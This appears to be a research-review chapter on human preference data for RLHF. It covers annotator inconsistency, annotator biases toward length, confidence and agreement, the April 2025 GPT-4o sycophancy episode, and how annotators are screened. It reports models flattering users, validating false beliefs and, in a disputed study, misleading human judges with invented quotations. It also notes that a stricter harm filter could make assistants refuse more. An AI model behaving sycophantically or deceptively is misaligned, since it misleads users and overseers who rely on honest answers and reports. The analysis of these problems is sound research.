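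Annotators who give reasons for a choice may not have had those reasons when they made it. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) adapted a psychology experiment on "choice blindness", in which researchers secretly swap a person's choice for the rejected option and see whether the person notices. Each of the 50 online participants had four choices swapped, and 39 participants reported none of the swaps. Some defended the answer they had rejected. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests that it reflected a real preference. People may also notice a swap and say nothing. The experiment is therefore better evidence against trusting written justifications, such as the sentence or two that NVIDIA collected with each score, than evidence that the original choices reflected no real preference.

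### The same annotator in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar inconsistencies in two existing datasets: PRISM, which has scores from 1 to 100, and *PluriHarms* (2026), in which people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. They chose 15 because it is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a single annotator's scores.

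| Dataset | Inconsistent pairs | Share of all pairs | Median annotator's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

In the PRISM row, the median annotator's inconsistency rate of 56.4% is almost three times the pooled rate. The median seems to come from a larger set of pairs. In the paper's appendix, a check at the same similarity threshold covers 43,933 PRISM pairs instead of 683 and finds 55% of them inconsistent. The gap could also arise if a few consistent annotators supplied most of the pairs.

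PRISM's participants could score up to four answers to their opening message, which gives up to six pairs with an identical prompt per conversation, or as many as 48,000 pairs over 8,011 conversations. The paper doesn't report how much of the larger pool consists of these pairs. If most of it does, then most of the "inconsistency" is people giving different scores to different answers, which PRISM was designed to collect. Even in the smaller set, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same answer as well as the same prompt.

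The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It rests on seven pairs of prompts and 100 annotators. Three of the pairs ask for the same thing in different words. In the other four, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic detail about cruelty to a cat, so annotators should score the two prompts differently. According to the appendix, annotators rated that prompt more harmful by more than 15 points about 106 times. The 240 "inconsistent" pairs appear to include these correct judgements.

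A stricter count in the same paper is more believable. It includes pairs of equivalent prompts only if they were more than 30 points apart, and other pairs only if they differed by more than 15 points in the wrong direction. Of the 673 pairs, 78 (11.6%) met these criteria. Among the equivalent prompts alone, 16.7% of pairs did.

The most extreme case involved two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator scored the first 100 and the second 0. Part of the difference may be real, because the first request mentions ignoring alarms and the second maximising power. A single researcher had judged the two equivalent, but annotators on average scored the second 15 points lower, so as a group they apparently disagreed. Still, it is hard to think of a considered view that would put the two requests at opposite ends of the scale.

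The team also ran its own survey of 15 people, two of whom (about 13%) gave inconsistent scores to reworded content.

### "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100

In their strictest test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the PRISM cases in which the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. They classified 25 of these 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts of confusion or inattention, and one as a real but unsettled preference.

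In the best-known case, a user wrote "Hello" and the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" One annotator scored this reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers call this a non-attitude because they can't imagine a preference that would produce those scores. Their example of a constructed preference is a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one person scored 87 and 54. The answer could seem balanced one day and evasive another. One of their examples of an artefact is a reply that merely repeated the user's words. The annotator gave it 1 on one occasion and 47 on the other, when they presumably hadn't read it.

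These examples illustrate the types well, but they are weak evidence of how common each type is. The researchers selected cases that were already inconsistent, and they acknowledge that this rules out estimating a base rate. They call 57% of the cases non-attitudes, which is 25 of 44 cases from a dataset of 68,371 scored answers. The "Hello" annotator's three scores make three pairs, so that annotator alone may account for three of the 25.

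The classification is also partly circular. The researchers decided beforehand that people were unlikely to hold real preferences about greetings and similar small talk, and they used that judgement in classifying the cases. The paper then presents the result, that all 18 small-talk cases were non-attitudes, as support for its categories. The scores also don't show whether an annotator had no preference or was bored and moved the slider arbitrarily. PRISM showed opening replies side by side, so the annotator may have scored a greeting against whatever appeared next to it.

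### Do inconsistent annotators change the majority?

The paper's most consequential figure is that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. This analysis measures inconsistency in another way. The researchers sorted prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores:

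inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / average variance in random sets of the same size

A ratio near 1 means that the theme made no difference to the person's scores. Most annotators averaged below 1, so the theme did make some difference to theirs. The steadier half of the annotators, those with the lower ratios, rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Across all annotators, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65. In simulations that drew five annotators at a time, using only the steadier half changed some majority verdicts from harmless to harmful or the reverse.

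The ratio compares scores for different prompts, so it doesn't show whether an annotator changed their mind. An annotator who gave every self-harm prompt a score between 95 and 100, and harmless prompts elsewhere a score near 0, would have a ratio close to 0 because her scores hardly vary within the theme. A second annotator who gave 20 to a question about recognising warning signs and 95 to a request for instructions would have a much higher ratio, yet he may be the more careful reader. Strict annotators who score near the maximum will tend to look consistent on this measure whether or not their judgements are better.

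The filter is also drastic, since it removes half the annotators. In the appendix, verdicts changed for 17 prompts when the simulation used only the steadier half and for 11 when it used only the less steady half. Some close verdicts would probably change with any half of the annotators, and the paper doesn't compare its filter with removing half at random. A developer who adopted the filter would get stricter harm labels and perhaps an assistant that refuses more often, so adopting it should be treated as a policy decision rather than as data cleaning.

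Nobody has yet shown that the filter makes a better assistant, and Ghafouri and colleagues say that its effect on reward models remains an open question. PluriHarms is also only indirect evidence about preference data. It lists among its limitations that people rated prompts instead of answers, in English and in the United States. However, its main result was that models that adapted to individual annotators predicted their scores better than models built on consensus, which would be impossible if each person's scores were pure noise. Part of that gain could come from learning who scores high and who scores low.

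### Inattention, noise models and cost

These inconsistencies could just be due to inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues argue otherwise because the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and score clear cases consistently, and because they vary with wording and type of content. The second point is fair, since random clicking shouldn't depend on whether a prompt concerns reactors or Goldman Sachs executives (24% of annotators differed by more than 30 points on the reactor pair, and 5% on the Goldman Sachs pair). They give no figures for the first point. Attention can also lapse selectively, and people would probably be most likely to stop bothering when rating small talk.

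Another objection is that better statistics could correct the problem. A reward model can include terms for each annotator's reliability or strictness and for each item's difficulty. The researchers agree that these tools exist but argue that the causes need different treatment. For example, a developer should discard a non-attitude but keep a weak preference. They add that the errors lean towards leniency, which ordinary noise models handle badly. This second argument depends on the questionable ratio, and a term for each annotator's strictness might account for much of the 13-point difference. Their first argument is stronger because no formula can determine whether a particular label reflects a preference if the dataset contains only one label per person per item.

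Checking whether labels are stable requires asking annotators the same questions more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add only $250 to a $5,000 project. Repeats would expose people who answer more or less at random, but not someone who always reads "helpful" as "comforting", because that person would give the same answer every time. To detect that, developers would have to interview annotators about how they understood the question, or compare how different groups respond to the same items.

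Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in the inconsistency ratio among 97 PluriHarms annotators. Collecting this information therefore can't replace asking annotators to label the same items again.

### Random errors and errors in one direction

How much bad labels matter depends on whether they cancel out. Suppose 90% of annotators truly prefer answer A to answer B, and 10% of all labels flip at random. A keeps 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the labels and gains 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% from people who preferred B, for a total of 82%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting reward gap is the natural logarithm of A's share divided by B's:

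without errors: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20

with 10% random flips: ln(0.82 / 0.18) = 1.52

The reward model becomes less confident but still ranks A first, as it would at any flip rate below 50%, given enough labels. A developer who knows the flip rate can also recover the true share. With an observed share of 82% and a flip rate of 10%, it is (0.82 − 0.10) / (1 − 2 × 0.10) = 0.90. The main cost is money, because the developer needs about two and a half times as many labels to be equally sure that A is ahead.

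Errors in one direction can reverse the ranking. Suppose that 60% of annotators would, on reflection, prefer an answer that gently questions a user's account of a fight with her sister. A quarter of them choose the other answer anyway because it is longer or more flattering (the next section covers these biases), and nobody errs the other way. The better answer now gets 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% of the labels, and its reward gap over the other answer falls from 0.41 to −0.20. Only 15% of the labels are wrong, and if the same share had flipped at random, the better answer would still have won with 57%.

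Collecting more labels here only makes the developer more certain of the wrong result. The reward model can also learn an error that follows a pattern, which random flips do not. If annotators keep overrating flattery, flattery predicts their choices, and the model will give it a high score even on prompts that no annotator has seen. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to flatter more.

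For the same reason, a stable average is weak evidence that labels are unbiased. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of how people want advertisements to appear in assistants' answers, repeatedly split its filtered labels into random halves and compared the overall preferences in each, finding a reliability of about 0.97. Random errors had largely averaged out, but a bias shared by most annotators would have appeared in both halves and made them agree just as well.

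## Which unwanted qualities do annotators reward?

Annotators tend to share a preference for answers that are long, neatly formatted or confident, that open well, or that agree with the user. Any of these qualities can be a merit. A long answer may include more useful information, and an assistant should agree with a user who is right. But annotators sometimes choose an answer for one of these qualities over a better answer. The dataset rarely records the reason for a choice, so the reward model learns to give higher scores for the quality itself.

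### How a slight leaning becomes a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens next when the shared taste is for agreeing with a user's false belief. They start from the usual RLHF goal, in which β is the price of drifting from the starting model. The assistant that best meets this goal has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

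(Their paper uses β for the inverse of this price, so a large β there means strong optimisation.)

Suppose a user states a mistaken belief. The starting model agrees in 30% of its answers and corrects the user in the rest, and annotators choose the agreeing answer over the correction 55% of the time. The reward gap is ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.22, and the assistant agrees 34% of the time. With β at 0.1, the same gap multiplies the odds by 7.4, and the assistant agrees 76% of the time. With β at 0.05, it agrees 96% of the time, even though annotators preferred the correction in 45% of comparisons.

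Developers get a similar effect if they sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score. If every agreeing answer scored even slightly higher than every correction, the highest-scoring of 16 answers would be a correction only when all 16 were, which happens about 0.3% of the time. Real scores also vary for other reasons, so the effect is usually weaker.

The effect also depends on the starting model. If it agrees with the mistaken user only 1% of the time, the same training at β = 0.1 raises that to about 7%. A developer can't rule out the problem by checking that corrections score higher on average, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can outweigh that average when optimisation is strong. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common, and that the gaps predicted which way the assistant's behaviour drifted.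 The first part of their analysis applies to any feature of an answer, including its length.

### Length, formatting and opening words

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers score summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5. Scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive. The researchers also cite a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answer to a human's 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. That study attributed the preference to a wordy, chatty style. However, people still preferred the human answer more often than not, and the effect of length can't be isolated because tone varied too.

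Length is the easiest of these biases to correct because a program can count words. One method is to add a term for length when fitting the reward model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) + w × (length of A − length of B))))

The weight w captures the part of the annotators' choices that length alone can explain. The developer then drops that term and trains the assistant on r. Suppose w is 0.2 per 100 words, and an answer 300 words longer than the alternative wins 65% of the time. The total gap is 0.62, of which length accounts for 0.60, so the two answers are about equally good by this measure. But some of those 300 words may have been useful, and the correction removes credit for them too.

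The same approach works for formatting, since a program can also count bullet points, headings and bold type. Lambert considers wordiness and formatting habits easier to detect and reduce than sycophancy, though he gives no figures for how well the corrections work.

He also warns of prefix bias, in which the beginning of an answer influences the choice too much. Hosking and colleagues report a similar result. They sometimes showed annotators an answer written for a different prompt. Annotators rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked it as containing more factual errors, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that annotators form a first impression and let it affect their other judgments.

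That doesn't prove that the opening words are the cause. A developer could test this by checking how well a model predicts the annotators' choices from the first sentence of each answer alone. Even accurate predictions would be ambiguous evidence, because answers that start well may also continue well.

### Confident answers and their errors

Hosking and colleagues' main experiment was about confidence. They gave several models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the answers. The researchers then checked a sample themselves. The table shows the share of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

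| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers rated the assertive answers the most accurate, but the researchers found them the least accurate. The researchers' ranking is uncertain because they checked only 300 examples across five styles, or about 60 per style, so the difference between error rates of 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. They also note that cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The evidence that the crowdworkers missed errors in assertive answers is much stronger, since they reported errors at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate.

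More assertive answers also got higher marks for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. For a given quality score, Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models. The models differed in other ways too, so Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality.

Giving accuracy its own label, an obvious way to separate it from style, didn't help these crowdworkers much. The instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But at 60p per pair and a median of just over £13 an hour, they would have had under three minutes to check two answers for seven kinds of error, which left little time to look things up.

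Separate labels may still improve the overall score. Annotators who had just checked for specific errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than other annotators' scores did. A developer could ask about accuracy first and overall quality second, although this only helps with errors that annotators notice. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained, well-incentivised annotators and careful aggregation, but didn't test either.

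### Do models learn to mislead their judges?

If annotators miss errors in convincing answers, RLHF might teach a model to be convincing when it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reported this effect. People had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument for the answer. One version of the model had gone through RLHF with a reward model trained on votes from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. People approved this version's answers 9.4 percentage points more often than those of the model before RLHF, but it was barely more accurate. They accepted its wrong answers 70.2% of the time, up from 46.7%. Some of the more persuasive arguments relied on invented quotations and statistics.

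In a similar experiment with computer programs, acceptance of wrong programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. This is weaker evidence about annotators' labels, because the reward came from passing two very simple tests.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this result. They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't question the general claim that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

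People under time pressure accepted more wrong answers from the models that Wen and colleagues had trained, so the study still shows that persuasive errors can get past human judges. But it is no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such models.

### Agreeing with the user

The standard early evidence on sycophancy comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's 2022 dataset. They then estimated how much each feature affected the annotators' choices with the others held constant. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Annotators also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's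 chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, but optimisation can enlarge such small preferences.

The team also tested the reward model used for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic answer above a plain correction 95% of the time. This widely quoted figure overstates the problem, because the correction gave no explanation and the sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts under another reward model. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

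*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a larger analysis from Meta, is more favorable to annotators. Its authors argue that earlier work often counted all agreement as sycophancy, including agreement with users who were right. They used a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer supported it. The fifth column below gives the overall gap in percentage points, and the last gives the gap for invalid claims about morality or other people. Community Alignment is a dataset from annotators in five countries.

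| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2022 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators have no general preference for flattery. In Anthropic's and Arena's data, the gap was around 14 points when the user had made a valid factual claim, and a good assistant should agree with such a claim.

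I̶t would be a mistake to take too much comfort from the small averages.

Excluding ties, annotators picked the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in the first two datasets, compared with 55% in the worked example. A reward model trained on such data might learn to favour agreement only when the user is right, which is harmless, or to favour agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility.

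The Arena figure for invalid moral claims is the most worrying one for developers of assistants that people turn to after a fight with a partner. Arena's voters are real users judging answers to their own messages, while Anthropic's annotators wrote their own messages as part of a job. The voters' personal stake in the answers may explain part of the difference, although the datasets also differ in their topics and models. The grading model matched the human majority on about 92% of test items, so gaps as small as 1.5 or 2.3 points call for some caution.

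### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a sycophantic assistant involved feedback from users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

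OpenAI published two accounts of sycophancy in GPT‑4o. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April 2025, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which made the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published three days later, gives more detail and describes worse behaviour than flattery, including validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

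Part of the second account simply records what the company did. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before release, the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and several were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and the company had no release test for it. OpenAI released the update because it gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' concerns, which it now calls the wrong decision.

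The company is less certain about the cause. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports results from retraining the model without the thumbs data, which would be the most direct test. The popular claim that thumbs-up buttons made ChatGPT sycophantic is therefore plausible but unproven.

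The company promised to treat problems of personality and behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and offer some users an early trial. In its first account, it promised to weigh long-term satisfaction more heavily when using feedback. This addresses the main problem, because a brief trial can show that people like an agreeable assistant but gives little evidence of whether they will trust it or be glad of its advice a month later.

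The first account also included a promise of more personalisation, which may increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Letting users choose a personality differs from giving the model a profile, but a developer should test both for sycophancy.

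### Why flattery is harder to correct

One proposed remedy is to have someone other than the user judge the answers. Sharma and colleagues tested this on a set of misconceptions by asking five crowdworkers, who had no internet access, to compare each sycophantic answer with a correction that included an explanation. The crowdworkers had no belief of their own to defend and usually preferred the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. A separate judge doesn't share the user's wish to be agreed with, but may still believe a convincing mistake.

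Another option is to change the reward model. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. This simple change made Claude 2's reward model somewhat better at choosing truthful answers. Without the added exchange, when the reward model picked the best of 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic, about 75% of its picks on the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge.

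Replacing annotators with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a small model trained against rubrics emphasising values such as empathy and supportiveness agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained on rubrics that played those values down. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen ones had effects in both directions. Still, a developer could easily write "be supportive" into a rubric without intending to reward agreement.

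Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising above its level in the starting model, while changing the trained assistant as little as possible. This penalty is harder to apply than a length penalty, which needs only a word count, because the developer has to know which beliefs are false and which answers endorse them.

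Unwarranted agreement is hardest to detect when the user's claim is about their own life. If a user writes that her sister has always resented her, neither an annotator nor a grading model can check whether that is true. An answer can acknowledge her hurt without endorsing her account of her sister, but an answer that does endorse it may differ by only a few words, and a program that counts words or bullet points can't tell the two apart.

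## How are annotators chosen and screened?

A developer who wants someone other than the user to judge answers has to choose annotators. Developers have picked people who agreed with them on a test, people who wrote well, people with professional credentials, and samples of the public. They also rely on volunteers, such as the visitors who vote on Arena. Each method suits a different idea of what annotators should contribute, but developers seldom say which one they have in mind.

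### OpenAI tested for agreement

OpenAI found its InstructGPT contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and gave candidates a screening test. Some customers' prompts dealt with sensitive subjects, and Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who could recognise them. The researchers labelled a set of prompts and answers, marking as sensitive anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, whether it was toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political. They then measured how often candidates' labels for the same set matched their own. They also compared candidates' rankings of several answers to a customer's prompt with their own rankings. Candidates also wrote replies to a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and the researchers scored each reply from 1 to 7.

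In the last part of the test, candidates said which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for. OpenAI wanted a team that could collectively recognise offence to many groups, but it couldn't legally hire by demographic criteria, so it asked this instead. The answers probably measured confidence as much as ability.

The researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and an average writing score of 6 out of 7. They treated these as soft cut-offs and made the final choice subjectively. Of the 40 or so contractors, 19 answered an anonymous survey. About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and just over half described themselves as Southeast Asian. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%).

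### Anthropic looked for good conversation

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic started with Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who held the site's "master" status, which marks a strong record. They also tried the general and international workforce and thought the quality was considerably lower, though they based this on spot-checks rather than a systematic comparison. They then reviewed the most prolific annotators, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. They banned a few people for very poor work but didn't screen anyone for agreement.

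This procedure favours people who label a lot, because Bai and colleagues judged quality only among the most productive annotators. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking, but 20 people in one country are a small group. The researchers also discouraged repetition, and suspect that annotators who had done the task many times drifted towards esoteric subjects.

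### PRISM sampled for breadth

Kirk and colleagues recruited PRISM's 1,500 participants through Prolific, a site where people take part in paid studies. For the United Kingdom and the United States, they used samples matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender, which required at least 300 people in each country. Prolific's other workers are concentrated in Europe and North America, so they set up 33 separate country studies, with quotas that gave each region a similar number of places. They also balanced men and women where they could.

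The participants were born in 75 countries, but they skew white, Western and educated. Even the census-matched samples were somewhat uneven. All participants spoke English, and 84% had already used a language model in some form.

Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to running a survey. They advise developers to define the target population first, fill quotas for its main groups, and recruit through several channels to reach people one channel would miss. PRISM used quotas but recruited everyone through one website, so in any group, such as older people or Kenyans, it could reach only those who already did paid online studies.

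### What is an annotator for?

Whether PRISM's participants are a better pool than OpenAI's contractors depends on the job annotators are meant to do. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto describes three possibilities. Under the extension model, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers don't have time for. Under the evidence model, annotators give the designers information they lack, either about the facts or about what a community thinks. Under the authority model, annotators decide on behalf of the public, and the designers have a reason to follow the decision even if they believe it is mistaken.

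Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. He classifies Anthropic's 2022 project as evidence because Anthropic let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

One of his examples is whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Suppose a developer instructs annotators to prefer the answer that declines. One annotator rejects this guideline and keeps choosing the answer that names Joe Biden, because she thinks a plain question should get a direct reply.

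| Annotators' job | Who should be in the pool | What to ask them | How to check the labels | What her label is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgement | People who judge as the developer would | Which answer best fits our policy? | Compare with the developer's own labels | An error |
| Give evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this answer true? | See whether informed people agree | Support for the claim that Biden won |
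| Give evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | Would most people find this answer acceptable? | Compare the sample with the population | One response in a poll |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | Should the assistant be able to say this? | Check the sampling, and that every vote counted | A vote |

Gold labels and agreement rates don't fairly test annotators drawn from a varied public, so for questions of opinion and authority the developer has to check instead how the annotators were sampled.

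Under the extension model, the developer may retrain or dismiss the annotator. Asking for her reasons first would be sensible, since the guideline may be bad, but the developer doesn't have to give her view any weight. If her job is to give evidence about facts, her label settles only part of the question, because knowing who won doesn't tell the developer whether the assistant should say so. If the developer is polling opinion and 30% of the sample agrees with her, dismissing her makes the poll less accurate. If the annotators have authority, dismissing her is like striking a voter off the roll for how she voted. Coyne recommends the authority model for this case because a refusal to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

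Coyne argues that contract workers can have authority even though the developer hires, instructs and pays them, because governments also create independent agencies and then keep their distance. That works in principle, but such agencies usually have legal protection, while a developer can quietly discard labels it dislikes. A representative sample is therefore not enough to give annotators authority, and Coyne accepts that the developer probably also has to consent to it. No developer had promised to follow PRISM's participants, so by that standard PRISM provides only evidence of their opinions.

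Problems arise when researchers mix these jobs without noticing. OpenAI asked candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could identify, which suggests it wanted knowledge its researchers lacked, but it also preferred candidates who agreed with the researchers about what was sensitive. Coyne thinks this design partly defeats itself. The two aims do conflict, but not severely, because the soft cut-off of 75% agreement left room for a fair amount of disagreement.

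Coyne proposes splitting the work among different groups. The developer can decide on style according to its own taste, people with relevant knowledge can judge a claim about medication, a community can say what it finds offensive, and a representative group can decide on political controversy. In a conversation with a distressed user, one pool might check whether the answer missed a sign of danger while another judged its tone. Separate pools cost more, and as Coyne acknowledges, someone still has to decide how to weigh their judgments when they conflict.

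### Does screening improve the labels?

Screening can remove people who click at random or don't understand the task, but short tests are a crude way to do this. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023) selected 29 annotators from 1,000 applicants. Among other requirements, applicants had to score more than 85% for agreement with in-house annotators on a ten-item test, where answering "neither" earned half a point.

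If nobody answers "neither", an applicant needs at least nine matches out of ten to pass. Someone guessing between two options has about a 1% chance of passing, so if all 1,000 applicants had guessed, about 11 would have passed. Someone who would agree with the in-house annotators on 80% of all items has only a 38% chance. The researchers also read applicants' reasons for their choices, which should have caught most of the lucky guessers. But they chose only test items on which four annotators all agreed, so the test didn't measure how applicants would handle contested ones.

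When a screening test includes contested items, selecting applicants who agree with the researchers filters out dissenters. Suppose the researchers think an assistant should decline political questions, and 30% of applicants think it should answer them. The test has 20 items, five of them political, and a pass mark of 75%. Applicants who share the researchers' view match them on each item 90% of the time, and 99% of these applicants pass. The dissenters disagree on all five political items, so they pass only if they match the researchers on all 15 of the others. If they also match on each of those 90% of the time, their chance of passing is 21%. Dissenters then make up only 8% of the people hired.

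If everyone labels political pairs according to their view, the chance that two annotators agree on such a pair was

before screening: 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 58%

after screening: 0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08 = 85%

Nobody has become more careful or changed their mind, but a developer looking at the agreement rate would think the labels had improved.

Something similar may have happened in *BeaverTails* (2023), a project to collect safety data. Its researchers and annotators disagreed about what made an answer harmless, especially on subjects such as marijuana legalisation and gun control, and the researchers decided that their criteria were too simple. They then worked with a data company, discussed its annotators' questions almost daily, and accepted a batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they inspected. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Clearer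 criteria probably account for some of the rise, but the annotators may also have learned which answer the researchers wanted on gun control. The agreement rate doesn't show how much each contributed.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) uses the same 90% threshold and warns that aiming for complete agreement could add the research team's own biases to the data. A 90% threshold carries the same risk to a lesser degree, particularly if the remaining disagreements are all about the same few subjects.

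OpenAI compared the annotators it had screened with a second group, hired from the same vendors without screening. The unscreened annotators agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, against 72.6% for the screened group. These figures don't show that the screening test made annotators more consistent. They don't show that it lowered agreement either, because the two groups may have labelled different material. The comparison also doesn't measure whether the test achieved its main purpose of finding people who notice sensitive content.

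Agreement is a more reasonable filter when the questions have right answers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) hired 30 people to judge debates between models about such questions. After a week of training with feedback, the researchers removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with other judges and anyone whose written explanations they had rated low. The two measures ranked people similarly, which is some evidence that low agreement reflected poor work. But the agreement rule would remove a quarter of the group however good everyone was, and on questions of values it would remove the people with the most unusual views.

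Training may matter more than the initial choice of annotators. *Cicero* (2018), a crowdsourcing project in which workers argued over their answers, found that filtering workers by their score on gold questions was ineffective because it didn't teach them the rules. The researchers replaced the filter with a quiz that explained each concept and gave feedback, and they dismissed workers who kept failing. After that, workers' initial accuracy on one task had no significant correlation with a later measure of how discerning they were.

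Ghafouri and colleagues found that personal traits hardly predict how steadily an annotator answers, so developers can't use them to screen for steadiness either. The researchers recommend giving each annotator at least 15 to 20 repeated items instead. Repeated items don't penalise an annotator who consistently disagrees with the researchers, as a test of agreement would. But 20 repeats give only a rough estimate, since an annotator who would repeat 80% of her choices in the long run could easily score 70% or 90%.

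### Professional credentials

For factual questions, a developer can screen by credentials instead. A pharmacist can spot a wrong dose that a lay annotator would miss, and a developer with no pharmacist on staff can't write the gold labels needed to test for that skill. Leading models are now trained partly on work by such experts. OpenAI, for example, mentions experienced professionals in its summary for GPT-6 Astra, but doesn't give their fields or pay, or say whether they compared answers or wrote them. Anthropic still uses crowd workers as well.

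Carefully selected annotators cost more even when they don't need a credential. The debate judges were fluent English speakers whom a vendor, Pareto, had vetted for general reasoning, and they earned $35 an hour, roughly three times the £9 an hour that PRISM paid.

A credential shows that someone has studied a field, but not that she shares the public's views on politics or would choose the kinder of two replies. Specialists are therefore better suited to giving evidence about facts than to Coyne's other jobs. A later section covers whether clinicians agree with one another about conversations with people in crisis.

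### Annotators who use chatbots

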